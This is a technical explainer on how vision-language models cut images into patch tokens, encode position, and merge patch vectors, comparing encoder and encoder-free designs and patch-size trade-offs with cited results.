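# How vision-language models turn images into tokens, and how finely their visual evidence can be located

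## How does a picture become a sequence of tokens?

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input and answers in text. Someone can give it a photograph of a receipt and ask for the total, or a screenshot and ask which button saves the file. Most of its parameters belong to an ordinary language model, which works on a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers, all of the same length). Text is easy to convert into this form because a program can split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and look up each token's vector in a table. In the Gemma 4 models, this table has about 262,000 entries, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) from Google DeepMind. The vector itself is also called a token.

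A digital image is an array of H rows by W columns by 3 numbers, the red, green and blue values of each pixel, so even a small picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers. Unlike text, it has no ready-made units such as words. Most current models cut the picture into small squares called patches, turn each patch into a vector, and run the vectors through the same kind of network that handles words. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) proposed this scheme for image classification and named the network the vision transformer. In a vision-language model, the vision transformer usually serves as the vision encoder, the part that turns patches into vectors describing them before the language model runs.

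### Attention and its price

A transformer is a stack of layers, and in each layer the tokens exchange information through a step called attention. Three learned matrices turn every token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the query of one token with the key of every token by taking their dot product (multiply number by number, then add up). It divides the results by the square root of the query's length, $D_h$, and a function called softmax rescales them so that they are positive and sum to 1. These are the attention weights, and the token receives the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight:

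$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{qk^{\top}}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right),\qquad \text{output}=Av$$

Several such comparisons, called heads, run in parallel, each with its own matrices. A small network then transforms each vector independently of the others.

Attention compares every token with every other, so computation grows with the square of the number of tokens. With one token per pixel, a 224 by 224 picture would have 50,176 tokens, and a single head in a single layer would compute about 2.5 billion attention weights. Patches of 16 by 16 pixels reduce this to 196 tokens and 38,416 weights. The grid of patches ignores the picture's content, so a patch edge can cut through the middle of a face or a letter.

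### From pixels to patch embeddings

Before cutting a picture into patches, the software resizes it so that whole patches fill it. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) developed *SigLIP 2*, a family of encoders that several vision-language models build on. They trained the standard version on images squeezed to 256 by 256 pixels, whatever their original shape. They also made a variant that nearly keeps the proportions by rounding height and width to multiples of the patch size.

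If the resized picture has H by W pixels and each patch has P by P, the number of patches is

$$N=\frac{HW}{P^2}.$$

A colour patch holds $3P^2$ numbers. The encoder arranges them in a row vector $x_i$ and multiplies it by a learned $3P^2 \times D$ matrix $E$, where $D$ is the length of the vectors inside the encoder. The product $x_iE$ is the patch embedding.

A grey image of 4 by 4 pixels, with one brightness value per pixel and patches of 2 by 2, is small enough to work by hand:

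$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2&8&9\\1&2&8&9\\5&5&0&4\\5&5&4&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Here N = 16/4 = 4. Read row by row, the four patches are (1, 2, 1, 2), (8, 9, 8, 9), (5, 5, 5, 5) and (0, 4, 4, 0). Suppose training has produced a matrix with columns (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) and (−½, ½, −½, ½). Multiplying a patch by the first column gives its average brightness, and multiplying it by the second gives how much brighter its right half is than its left. The embeddings are then (1.5, 1), (8.5, 1), (5, 0) and (2, 0). The last patch has a diagonal pattern, but a flat grey patch of brightness 2 would produce the same embedding, because two numbers cannot preserve all the information in four.

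Real encoders use many more numbers per patch. With 16-pixel patches, the 224-pixel picture gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 3 × 16² = 768 numbers each. The total is 196 × 768 = 150,528, the same as in the original picture, so cutting it into patches loses nothing. The smallest model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues has D = 768, so the matrix need not lose anything either. When they inspected the matrix of a larger model, its main components looked like basic patterns that could be combined to form the fine structure of a patch. The average and the left-right contrast in the toy example are crude versions of these patterns.

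### Position

The attention formula does not take the order of the patches into account. Swapping the top two patches of the toy image swaps their outputs but does not otherwise change them. Without information about position, an encoder would treat a picture as an unordered collection of patches, and could not distinguish a cup on a book from a book on a cup if both pictures contained the same patches.

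In the 2020 paper, the encoder solves this by adding a learned vector to each patch embedding, one for each of the N places in the grid. The vectors start out random, but after training they are similar for neighbouring places and for places in the same row or column, even though the encoder was never given the layout. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also tested how much position information helps. When classifying ImageNet photographs from five labelled examples per class, the encoder reached 61.4% accuracy without it and 64.2% with the learned vectors. Using separate vectors for rows and columns gave 64.0%, as did a scheme based on the distance between patches. They suspect the schemes scored similarly because a 14 by 14 grid is small enough to learn easily with any of them. The gap of about three points probably understates how much position matters to a vision-language model, because fur and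 grass are often enough to identify the animal in a photograph but not to say what is to its left.

A learned table of position vectors has a fixed number of entries, but pictures vary in size, so researchers usually stretch the table to fit. Tschannen and colleagues store 256 position vectors, treat them as a 16 by 16 grid, and interpolate between them to match the resized picture's grid.

Rotary position encoding takes another route. It treats pairs of numbers in the query and the key as points in a plane and rotates them by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a query at position n and a key at position m, the comparison becomes

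$$\mathrm{Re}\left[q_n k_m^{*}\,e^{i(n-m)\theta}\right],$$

where $k_m^{*}$ is the complex conjugate of the key and θ sets the speed of rotation. Position enters only through the difference n − m. For images, half of the pairs rotate with the column and half with the row. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) works this through for a query of four numbers at column $m_1$ and row $m_2$: the first two numbers turn by $m_1\theta$ and the other two by $m_2\theta$. Take two patches in row 5, at columns 2 and 4. Their column pairs differ by an angle of 2θ and their row pairs by none, and the same holds for two patches in row 1 at columns 10 and 12. "Two to the right" therefore has the same effect on the comparison anywhere in the picture, and a larger picture needs no new table entries.

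In practice, a head has many pairs that rotate at different speeds. In the version described in *Rotary Position Embedding for Vision Transformer* (Heo, Park and colleagues, 2024), the speeds range from one radian per patch down to about a hundredth of that, so fast pairs separate neighbouring patches and slow pairs separate distant ones. Heo and colleagues argue that rotating by column and by row separately handles diagonal directions poorly, and they propose learned speeds that mix the two. The mixed version did better in their tests, but the Gemma 4 encoders use the separate version, together with position vectors added at the start. Qwen3-VL, a model family from Alibaba's Qwen Team, likewise combines rotary encoding with a stretched table, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

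### Through the encoder and into the language model

Suppose, for example, that a photograph 1,200 pixels wide and 800 high is given to one of the larger Gemma 4 models with a budget of 280 visual tokens, the vectors that the language model will receive for the image. This model has 16-pixel patches and later merges them in blocks of 3 by 3, so the resizing rule in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* works in squares 48 pixels on a side. It scales the photograph to the area of 280 such squares, about 984 by 656 pixels, and rounds each side down to a multiple of 48. The result is 960 by 624, which changes the proportions very slightly.

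The encoder cuts this image into 60 × 39 = 2,340 patches and turns the 768 numbers in each into a vector of length 1,152. The vectors then pass through 27 layers, in which every patch can draw on information from every other. In the 2020 model, some attention heads in the lowest layers already gathered information from most of the image, while others drew on nearby patches. In the second half of the network, most heads gathered information from widely separated patches. The encoder outputs one vector per patch, but each vector also contains information from outside its patch's 256 pixels.

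Next, the model pools each 3 by 3 block of patch vectors into one, reducing 2,340 vectors to 260. Merging is optional, and methods differ. Gemma 3 averaged 4 by 4 blocks, reducing 4,096 patch vectors to 256 visual tokens (*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). Qwen3-VL compresses 2 by 2 blocks with a small network.

A projector then converts the merged vectors into a form the language model can use, because the language model's own vectors have a different length and their numbers mean something else. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA, an early open model whose projector was a single learned matrix that mapped image features into the space of word vectors. Today the projector is more often a two-layer network. *GroundAnything* (2026), a model for locating objects, joins four patch vectors of length 1,024 end to end and passes the resulting 4,096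 numbers through two layers to produce a vector of length 2,560, the width of its language model. Its projector has 27 million parameters, compared with 401 million in the encoder.

From here on, the language model handles a visual token like any other. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes how Qwen2.5-VL places the image vectors in the context alongside the word vectors, and many models add special markers where the image starts and ends. Unlike a word vector, which comes from a finite table, a visual token can be any point in the space. The encoder usually runs without access to the text, so the same picture at the same resolution yields the same visual tokens whatever the user asks.

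When image tokens are ordered row by row, two tokens that are vertically adjacent in the image may be dozens of places apart in the sequence. Qwen3-VL gives the language model separate position numbers for height and width. The document reader in *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) keeps plain one-dimensional positions, on the grounds that the encoder's vectors already contain the layout. Models also differ in the direction of attention. Text tokens attend only to earlier tokens. In the models trained for *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), image tokens attend to one another in both directions, and the text that follows attends to all of them.

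### What current encoders changed

Models still cut the picture into patches, flatten them and multiply them by a matrix, almost exactly as they did in 2020. But they increasingly take the picture at its own size and proportions instead of resizing it to a fixed square. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) says this preserves layout and small print that resizing distorts. Training has changed too. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their encoder to classify images, whereas SigLIP 2 was trained mainly to match captions to pictures. Qwen3-VL, which starts from SigLIP 2, also takes vectors from three intermediate depths of the encoder and adds them to the visual tokens in the first three layers of the language model. This gives the language model more visual information without lengthening the sequence.

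Some developers do not start from a pretrained encoder. Moonshot AI trained the encoder of Kimi K3 from scratch together with the language model, and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 has no encoder at all. It divides the image into patches of 48 by 48 pixels, or 6,912 numbers each, multiplies each patch by a single matrix, adds position vectors, and passes the results to the language model. Information from different patches is combined only inside the language model.

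Brown and colleagues compared these designs using the same data and total computation. An encoder trained from scratch matched pretrained ones. Models without an encoder did worse on questions about images, especially those that required reading text and charts, even when the language model had extra parameters to match the encoder's size. The language models had at most 6.4 billion parameters, so the gap might differ in larger ones. Vision-only parameters in the early layers of the language model did about as well as a separate encoder, which suggests that having parameters reserved for vision matters more than having a separate encoder.

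### Seeing, pointing and explaining

Each visual token is assigned a rectangle of the original picture, called its cell. A cell is not necessarily the smallest thing a model can make out. The question "how fine is its vision?" can mean three things, and a photograph of a shop shelf with a small price tag shows how they differ.

Here, a model sees a detail if changing that detail in the pixels can change the model's answer. If someone edits the last digit of the price from 3 to 8 and the model's reading changes accordingly, the model sees the digit, even if the digit fills only a corner of a cell. A visual token consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and some of them may well encode what is inside the cell and where.

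Asked for the location of the tag, a typical model writes coordinates as text. These coordinates can fall between the lines of the grid, but they can also be wrong, and a model may read a price correctly yet draw the box around the wrong tag. Developers train models to locate objects. The Qwen Team prepared separate training data for this, and Tschannen and colleagues had a temporary text decoder predict box coordinates while their encoder was learning.

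Researchers can study which regions of an image influenced a model's answer with an attribution map, which scores each part of the image by its influence on the output. If the method gives one score to each visual token, a digit on a price tag and the currency sign next to it get the same score whenever they fall in the same cell, however well the model distinguishes them. A box the model draws to show its evidence can't replace the map, because the model may box the tag perfectly when it actually took the price from a poster on the wall behind.

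## What does the choice of patch size decide?

Patch size most directly affects the amount of computation. Since N = HW/P², halving the side of a patch gives four times as many patches and sixteen times as many comparisons in attention. A 224 × 224 pixel image yields 49 patches of 32 × 32 pixels, 196 of 16 × 16, or 784 of 8 × 8. One attention head in one layer then computes 2,401, 38,416 or 614,656 attention weights, respectively.

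The encoder as a whole slows down less than this, because each layer also multiplies every vector by several matrices, and that work grows only in proportion to N. In a vision transformer of the usual proportions, a layer needs about

$$12ND^2+2N^2D$$

multiplications, where D is the length of the vectors. The first term covers the matrices and the second covers attention. With D = 768, the two terms are equal at 4,608 patches. Well below that number, halving the patch side costs little more than a factor of four, and far above it the factor approaches sixteen.

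*Scaling Laws in Patchification* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured how training time and memory use grow as patches shrink, using 224-pixel images. Halving the patch size from 16 pixels to 8 made a standard vision transformer 5.2 times slower to train, and halving it from 2 pixels to 1 made it 12 times slower. Memory use grew only fourfold each time, because the software computed attention in small blocks and never stored the full table of attention weights.

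### Does the embedding lose detail?

A common explanation for the benefit of small patches is that a large patch loses its fine detail when the model squeezes it into one vector. Wang and colleagues describe this loss as irreversible. But the 768 numbers of a 16-pixel patch fit into the vectors of both Gemma 4 encoders, which have 768 and 1,152 numbers. If no row of the embedding matrix E is a weighted sum of the other rows, two different patches always get different embeddings, and a fixed formula recovers the pixels:

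$$x_i=(x_iE)\,E^{\top}(EE^{\top})^{-1}.$$

The encoder may also add a position vector, but this is the same for every picture with the same grid, so it can be subtracted first. A linear map from a colour patch P pixels on a side to an embedding of D numbers can keep everything about the patch only if 3P² is at most D. With D = 1,152, that allows patches of up to 19 pixels on a side. A 32-pixel patch holds 3,072 numbers, so the map would lose at least 1,920 independent patterns of pixel changes. Adding any of these patterns to a patch leaves its embedding unchanged.

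Even if the pixels are recoverable in principle, the model may not use them. Training can shrink some patterns until rounding errors obscure them, and later layers can discard information that the embedding kept. Merging patches can lose more. Often the largest loss comes earlier, when the software resizes the picture, and no choice of patch size can recover the lost pixels. With a budget of 280 visual tokens, Gemma 4 shrinks a phone photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels to 912 by 672, so each remaining pixel replaces about twenty.

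In the encoder-free Gemma 4, the embedding uses a matrix to turn the 6,912 numbers of each patch into a vector of 3,840 numbers, according to Hugging Face's *Gemma4 Unified*, the documentation for running the model. This loses at least 3,072 of the input's dimensions. The matrix has about 26.5 million entries, and most of the module's other parameters, out of 35 million in total, are in two tables of position vectors. Before the multiplication, the model also normalises each patch by subtracting its average and dividing by its spread, which removes the patch's overall brightness and contrast.

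How much this matters depends on which patterns are lost. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, so many of the 6,912 numbers are nearly redundant, and training can discard patterns that rarely occur. *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary* (Zhou, Wu and Jiang, 2026) reports that this model's visual tokens keep enough pixel detail to recover short pieces of text, whereas the encoder outputs of Qwen3-VL and InternVL, another model family, revealed where the text was but not its strokes. Qwen3-VL still reads documents well, so an encoder can apparently preserve which word is written without preserving its appearance.

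### Down to single pixels

Wang and colleagues also tested how much accuracy improves as patches get smaller. They trained image classifiers on ImageNet-1k, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, with patches from 16 pixels on a side down to one. At one pixel per patch, a 224-pixel picture becomes 50,176 tokens. Standard attention required too much computation for that, so they used a vision transformer only up to 4,096 tokens. For longer sequences they used Adventurer, a network that passes information along the sequence instead of comparing every pair of tokens, so its computation grows in proportion to N. The table gives the accuracy of the base-sized Adventurer and the estimated time for one pass through the training pictures on a single A100 graphics processor.

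| Patch side (pixels) | Tokens | Hours, vision transformer | Hours, Adventurer | Accuracy, Adventurer |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 16 | 196 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 82.6% |
| 8 | 784 | 1.86 | 1.76 | 83.9% |
| 4 | 3,136 | 9.79 | 6.86 | 84.3% |
| 2 | 12,544 | 80.06 | 27.45 | 84.5% |
| 1 | 50,176 | 967.99 | 115.08 | 84.6% |

Accuracy rose at every step, but the first halving added 1.3 points and took about four times as much computation, while going from 4-pixel patches to single pixels added 0.3 points and took about seventeen times as much. The gain was much larger on small pictures. On pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, which 16-pixel patches reduce to 16 tokens, the vision transformer's accuracy rose from 68.2% to 81.3% when the patches shrank to single pixels.

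Wang and colleagues tested whether the longer sequence alone explained the gain by keeping the 16-pixel patches and interpolating between their tokens to add more. Lengthening the sequence to 12,544 tokens this way added 0.2 points, compared with 1.9 for real 2-pixel patches. They conclude that small patches keep information that large ones compress away.

Their results on 64-pixel pictures fit poorly with that conclusion. An 8-pixel patch holds 192 numbers and the transformer's vectors hold 768, so the embedding can hold every detail. Yet accuracy rose from 76.9% with 8-pixel patches to 80.1% with 4-pixel patches and 81.3% with single pixels. More likely, the detail survives in a large patch but is harder to use. Attention compares whole patches, so if an ear and the edge of a window share a patch, the network has to separate them within a single vector. If they are in different tokens,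 it can compare them directly. With smaller patches, the network also does more computation per pixel.

The study also found that smaller patches improved localization. In semantic segmentation, which assigns a category to every pixel, the score was intersection over union (IoU), averaged over categories. IoU is the area that the predicted and true regions share divided by the total area they cover. With only a linear layer on top, the base-sized Adventurer scored 44.0 with 16-pixel patches and 46.8 with 2-pixel patches. Adding a large decoder, a network that turns coarse features into a detailed map, raised the 16-pixel score to 45.7, a smaller gain than the 2-pixel patches gave. In object detection, which requires a box around each object, average precision rose from 48.4 with 16-pixel patches to 50.3 with 4-pixel patches.

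### How far this carries over to vision-language models

Unlike these classifiers and detectors, a vision-language model also processes visual tokens in a language model, so each additional token adds computation there unless the model merges patches first. With merging, a smaller patch does not necessarily produce a smaller cell.

Another way to use more tokens is to keep the patch size and shrink the original picture less. Doubling the height and width of the resized picture gives the same number of patches as halving the patch side, but it also keeps more detail from the original. ImageNet photographs average about 490 by 430 pixels, so a 224-pixel version has already lost detail. Wang and colleagues found that 448-pixel pictures in 16-pixel patches gave 0.4 points higher accuracy than 224-pixel pictures in 8-pixel patches, with similar compute. The benefit stopped once they enlarged pictures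 beyond their original size. People often give vision-language models screenshots and scans much larger than ImageNet photographs, so these models probably benefit more from extra pixels than from smaller patches. Gemma 4's fixed patch size and adjustable token budget fit this reasoning.

*What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (Ge, Li and Qiu, 2026) tests finer patches in small encoder-free models. It compares a model's loss when predicting a text from the intact picture with its loss when the picture's patches are shuffled. The difference is called layout information and is given in nats, units of information based on the natural logarithm. Reading depends on layout, because shuffling keeps most of the letters but scrambles their order. After training on 20 billion tokens, models with 158 million parameters and 32-pixel patches had 0.04 nats of layout information on pictures of documents, while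 a model with 16-pixel patches had 0.01. On general questions about pictures, the model with finer patches had more layout information, 0.07 nats against 0.03 to 0.04.

Finer patches used four times as many tokens per picture, so with the same number of training tokens the model was trained on only about a third as many pictures. At this small scale, finer patches did not improve reading enough to make up for the smaller number of pictures. The experiment does not show how they would affect a large model trained on the same number of pictures at each patch size. The classifiers' gains are good evidence that fine patches make detail easier to use, but they do not predict how many points a vision-language model would gain.

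### Doing without the encoder

If a linear embedding can keep most of the pixels, a model may not need a separate encoder. Google left it out of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 to reduce delay and memory use, according to *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*. The larger models in the family have a 550-million-parameter encoder, which must finish before the language model can start, according to Grootendorst's *A Visual Guide to Gemma 4 12B*.

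*How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared the two designs with everything else held as equal as possible. Both used the same pictures and training data, and both produced one visual token for every 32 by 32 pixels. One used a pretrained SigLIP 2 encoder followed by 2 by 2 merging, and the other used a linear embedding of 32-pixel patches. The largest encoder-free model they benchmarked, with 33 billion parameters, averaged 51.2 across eleven benchmarks, against 57.7 for its counterpart with an encoder. On DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned documents, it scored 57.0 against 68.9. The gap was much smaller on CV-Bench, which tests counting, depth and spatial relations. The scores there were 53.8 and 56.2, and the encoder-free design was ahead at two of the six model sizes.

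The average gap had been 11.4 points for models with 8 billion parameters, so it narrowed as the models grew. To estimate where the gap would close, Chen and colleagues fitted curves to the loss on text that accompanies pictures. At the largest training budget in the data, 10²¹ arithmetic operations, the encoder-free design needed about 1.6 times as much computation to reach the same loss. The curves cross at about 6 × 10²¹ operations, a small fraction of the roughly 10²⁵ used to train a recent flagship model. Chen and colleagues expect the crossing to come considerably later for reading text, using screenshots and writing captions than for science diagrams and charts. The estimate depends on extending the curves to six times the largest budget in the data, keeping the encoder at a fixed size, and assuming that both designs approach the same lowest possible loss.

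The controlled study by Brown and colleagues gives reason for caution. Its encoder-free models were worse at answering questions about pictures, even at its largest compute budget of 2.9 × 10²² operations, which is past the predicted crossing. The two results do not quite contradict each other, because Brown and colleagues trained relatively small models on very long runs, for which Chen and colleagues also predict a later crossing. Brown and colleagues also measured answers to questions, while Chen and colleagues fitted a loss. Still, the comparison suggests that models with equal loss may not be equally good at vision.

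Brown and colleagues used 14-pixel patches, which hold 588 numbers each, and the language model's vectors hold at least 2,048 in their main comparisons. A linear embedding could therefore keep every pixel value, so lost pixels cannot be the main reason the encoder-free models did worse.

Ge and colleagues came closer to identifying what an encoder contributes. They gave a language model with 323 million parameters either a linear embedding or a SigLIP 2 encoder whose parameters stayed fixed during training. On pictures of documents, the model with the encoder had 0.70 nats of layout information, which means that the intact arrangement of patches roughly doubled the typical probability of the correct next piece of text. The model without the encoder had 0.06 nats. When the patches were in random order, the two models did about equally well on five of six types of picture, so the encoder's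 advantage came from relating patches to one another. For digits in answers about documents, seeing the picture raised accuracy from 62% to 90% with the encoder, but by only 2 to 3 points without it.

A randomly initialized encoder of the same design gave no such advantage during its first 8 billion training tokens. Brown and colleagues' from-scratch encoders that matched pretrained ones had trained for much longer, at least the equivalent of 56 billion text tokens. Long training therefore seems able to make up for the lack of pretraining. Encoder-free models can also catch up, at least partly. Ge and colleagues measured 0.53 to 0.76 nats for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 and two other public encoder-free families, which overlaps with the 0.65 to 0.82 nats of recent models with encoders. At about 260 visual tokens, though, the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4, which has an encoder, was still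 0.20 nats ahead of the encoder-free Gemma 4.

### Objects that cross the grid

Relating patches to one another matters because the grid ignores what is in the picture. Suppose a letter fills a square w pixels on a side and lands at a random position. For w no larger than P, the chance that it falls entirely within one patch is

$$\left(\frac{P-w+1}{P}\right)^2.$$

A randomly placed letter of 8 by 8 pixels has a 61% chance of falling entirely within one patch when patches are 32 pixels wide, 32% when they are 16 pixels wide, and under 2% when they are 8 pixels wide. Smaller patches split more objects, but a patch that contains part of an object is less likely to contain anything else.

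When a patch border runs through a letter, the left and right parts are embedded separately, and neither vector identifies the letter. Attention in the following layers has to combine them. Shifting the image a few pixels changes where the grid cuts the letter, which changes the embeddings, so the model has to learn that many different pairs of fragments represent the same letter. Without an encoder, the early layers of the language model have to do this, and Chen and colleagues found that those layers changed the visual tokens much more than in models with encoders.

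A patch border through an object does not by itself prevent the model from detecting the object or giving its coordinates accurately. But an attribution map with one score per visual token spreads the object's score over several cells, each of which may also include some background.

Tokens can instead follow the outlines of things in the image. In *Subobject-level Image Tokenization*, Chen, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2025) argue that large square patches mix several things in combinations that rarely recur in training, while small ones use many tokens on a clear sky. They compare a grid to cutting text into chunks of a fixed number of letters instead of the pieces of words that language models use. Whole objects would be too coarse for a question about the handle of a cup, and programs that divide a picture into objects cover only a limited list of categories. Their method, EPOC, is therefore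 designed to divide images into parts of objects.

EPOC first runs a small network of 3.7 million parameters that estimates the probability that each pixel lies on a boundary. It then treats these probabilities as heights in a landscape and floods it from basins, which are formed by the pixels below a chosen threshold. It draws a border where water from two basins meets. Every pixel ends up in exactly one region, and each region becomes a token. Raising the threshold merges finer parts into larger regions.

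On five datasets, the regions matched outlines drawn by people far better than square patches did. Vision-language models trained with these regions as tokens learned faster and generalised better than models trained with square patches, while using fewer visual tokens. An attribution map with one score per token would highlight the outline of a price tag instead of the squares it touches. But the training tests covered only object recognition and detailed captioning. Reading dense text may be harder, since a page contains thousands of small outlines. The method also depends on the boundary network. If the network misses the edge between a white tag and a white shelf, both end up in the same token.

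## How are fine patches merged into fewer tokens, and what is lost?

Most vision-language models keep the square grid rather than dividing a picture along its contours as EPOC does. They run the encoder on small patches and then merge neighbouring patch vectors, so the encoder can work at a fine scale while the language model, which usually does most of the computation, receives a shorter sequence. Developers merge the vectors by averaging them, joining them end to end, applying a convolution, or using learned queries.

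### Average pooling

Gemma 3 resizes every picture to 896 by 896 pixels, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). Its encoder outputs a 64 by 64 grid of patch vectors. The model then averages the 16 vectors in each 4 by 4 block, number by number, which leaves a 16 by 16 grid with one vector per visual token.

According to Google's developer guide *Vision understanding*, Gemma 4 does the same, merging each 3 by 3 block of patches into one token, so a budget of 280 visual tokens allows up to 2,520 patches.

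If a block contains k² patch vectors of d numbers each, the pooled vector is

$$t=\frac{1}{k^2}\sum_{i=1}^{k^2}v_i.$$

Each patch vector equals this average plus a difference, $v_i=t+\delta_i$, and the differences in a block add up to zero. Any other set of differences that adds up to zero gives the same t, so t contains no information about the differences. Averaging reduces the k²d numbers in a block to d. In the larger Gemma 4 models, 9 × 1,152 = 10,368 numbers become 1,152.

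Take a 2 by 2 block whose vectors have two numbers each. Suppose the first number measures how much black ink a patch contains and the second how much red ink:

$$\begin{pmatrix}(4,0)&(0,2)\\(2,2)&(2,0)\end{pmatrix}$$

The average is (2, 1). It would also be (2, 1) if the top two vectors were swapped, or if all four vectors were (2, 1). So you cannot tell from the average whether there was more black ink on the left or on the right, or whether the ink was spread evenly. A projector placed after the averaging cannot recover this information, however large it is.

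### What the encoder can do before the averaging

Swapping two patches in the picture differs from swapping their vectors, because the encoder runs before the averaging and has information about position. After a swap in the picture, it can output different vectors with a different average.

For the average to preserve which content was where, the encoder has to represent the same content differently in different places, and do so by more than adding a position vector. If its output were content plus position, $v_i=c_i+p_i$, the average would be the average content plus the average position, and neither depends on how the content was arranged.

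One way is to reserve a separate slot for each place in the block. Suppose the encoder needs to pass on only the amount of black ink, which is 4, 0, 2 and 2 in the example, and has vectors of four numbers. It can put the top-left patch's ink in the first slot, the top-right patch's in the second, and so on:

$$(4,0,0,0),\quad(0,0,0,0),\quad(0,0,2,0),\quad(0,0,0,2)$$

The average is (1, 0, 0.5, 0.5), and multiplying it by four recovers the ink in every patch. If the top two patches trade places in the picture, the average becomes (0, 1, 0.5, 0.5). With nine patches per block and vectors of 1,152 numbers, an encoder could preserve 128 numbers about each patch in this way. It could also use attention to recognise what the whole block shows, such as the digit 3, and store that description in all nine vectors, so that averaging would leave it intact.

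Averaging limits how much information about a block can survive, but the encoder's training determines which information that is. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) provides evidence that networks can learn to preserve position. The study used convolutional networks, an older design for images, and found that a network could learn to report a location even after the whole grid was averaged into a single vector. Reordering the numbers in that vector harmed this ability much more than it harmed object recognition, which suggests that the network had stored position in particular entries.

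It is less clear whether the Gemma encoders learn to prepare for averaging. Google DeepMind tuned the Gemma 3 encoder on visual-assistant tasks, then kept it fixed while training the language model. The encoder could therefore have learned this only during the earlier tuning, and only if the averaging step was already in place. The larger Gemma 4 models also have fixed encoders. Still, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, the 31-billion-parameter version with 1,120 visual tokens scores 92.0 on InfographicVQA, which asks questions about infographics, many with small print. Averages of nine vectors evidently keep enough information for the model to read a great deal of text.

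### Joining vectors end to end

Qwen2.5-VL also merges 2 by 2 blocks, but it concatenates the four vectors instead of averaging them. For a picture of 24 by 24 patches, the encoder outputs 576 vectors of 1,280 numbers. Joining the four vectors in each block end to end gives 144 vectors of 5,120 numbers, and a two-layer network reduces each to 3,584 numbers, the width of the language model.

InternVL uses the same kind of merging, called pixel shuffle. InternVL3-14B's encoder cuts a 448 by 448 pixel image into a 32 by 32 grid of patches, which pixel shuffle reduces to 256 tokens, the figure given in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026). The survey *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025) lists the merging of four patch vectors by a small network under "pooling", so a model that "pools" does not necessarily average them.

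Concatenation itself loses nothing. The block in the example becomes (4, 0, 0, 2, 2, 2, 2, 0), and swapping its top two vectors gives (0, 2, 4, 0, 2, 2, 2, 0). If the projector subtracts the third number from the first, the result is 4 before the swap and −4 after. The encoder does not have to add position information to the vectors for this to work, because each patch's place in the block determines which weights the projector applies to it.

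Any loss comes when the projector compresses the long vector. It cannot keep every possible vector of 5,120 numbers distinct in 3,584, so some differences must disappear or become very hard to detect. But averaging would have left only 1,280 numbers, and here training can choose what to keep. Averaging is in fact one of the things the projector can learn. If A is the matrix that would follow an average, then

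$$\tfrac14\,[A\;A\;A\;A]\begin{pmatrix}v_1\\v_2\\v_3\\v_4\end{pmatrix}=At.$$

At the start of training, the merging network in *LLaVA-UHD v4* (Fang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) processes each of the four vectors separately and averages the results. Training can then give the four positions different weights.

The first matrix of the projector grows with the block, so concatenation needs more parameters for larger blocks. For small blocks, other methods may improve on concatenation only slightly. *Rethinking Sequence Compression with Test-time Regression* (2026) replaces concatenation with a small regression that the model fits to each block as it runs. With the Qwen3-VL encoder and 2 by 2 blocks, this raised the average benchmark score from 54.93 to 55.92.

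### Convolution and learned queries

A convolution replaces each vector in the grid with a weighted combination of itself and its neighbours, with a separate weight for each neighbouring position. The projector in *Honeybee* (Cha, Kang and colleagues, 2023) applies several convolutions, averages nearby vectors, and then applies several more convolutions. In the smaller model, it turns a 16 by 16 grid of patch vectors into a 12 by 12 grid of visual tokens. Because the first convolutions treat left and right differently, they can store the arrangement of neighbouring patches in the vectors before the averaging. With plain averaging, only the encoder can do this.

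Learned queries give up the grid. The projector has a fixed set of M query vectors, which it learns in training and uses for every picture. Through attention, each query forms a weighted average over the whole picture:

$$z_j=\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_{ji}\,Wv_i,\qquad j=1,\dots,M,$$

where $a_{ji}$ are the attention weights and W is a learned matrix. Idefics2, an open model from 2024, reduces 576 vectors of 1,152 numbers to 64 tokens of 4,096 numbers in this way. Its projector is a Perceiver resampler, which repeats the attention step in several layers. The number of tokens stays the same however large the picture is.

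The swap argument also applies here, but to the whole picture. Unless the projector adds its own position information, swapping any two patch vectors leaves all M tokens unchanged. The patch vectors contain information about position, so the queries can learn to extract it. With a grid, token order also gives the language model some of this information, because a token's place in the sequence corresponds to a place in the picture. Tokens from learned queries lack this correspondence because they are not tied to grid cells.

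### How much the grid matters

Cha and colleagues compared projectors on six tests of spatial understanding, such as judging where an object is or how two objects relate. With 144 tokens, a resampler averaged 43.9 and the convolutional projector 53.5. With 256 tokens, the resampler scored 45.6, a projector that converted each patch vector separately scored 52.6, and the convolutional one scored 56.3. Because each comparison used the same number of tokens, sequence length cannot explain the resampler's lower scores. In one photograph, the resampler attended mostly to a man and little to the meals, cups and people around him.

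Yao, Li and colleagues (2024) then showed in *DeCo* that most of this benefit did not require convolutions. They reduced 576 patch vectors to 144 tokens by plain averaging and compared this with convolution and with a Q-Former, an early kind of learned-query projector. On the same six types of spatial task, averaging scored 56.0, convolution 54.4 and the Q-Former 40.9, while keeping all 576 vectors scored 56.4. The differences were larger on RefCOCO, where the model has to give the coordinates of a box around a described object. Averaging scored 43.4 there, convolution 40.6 and the Q-Former 15.1.

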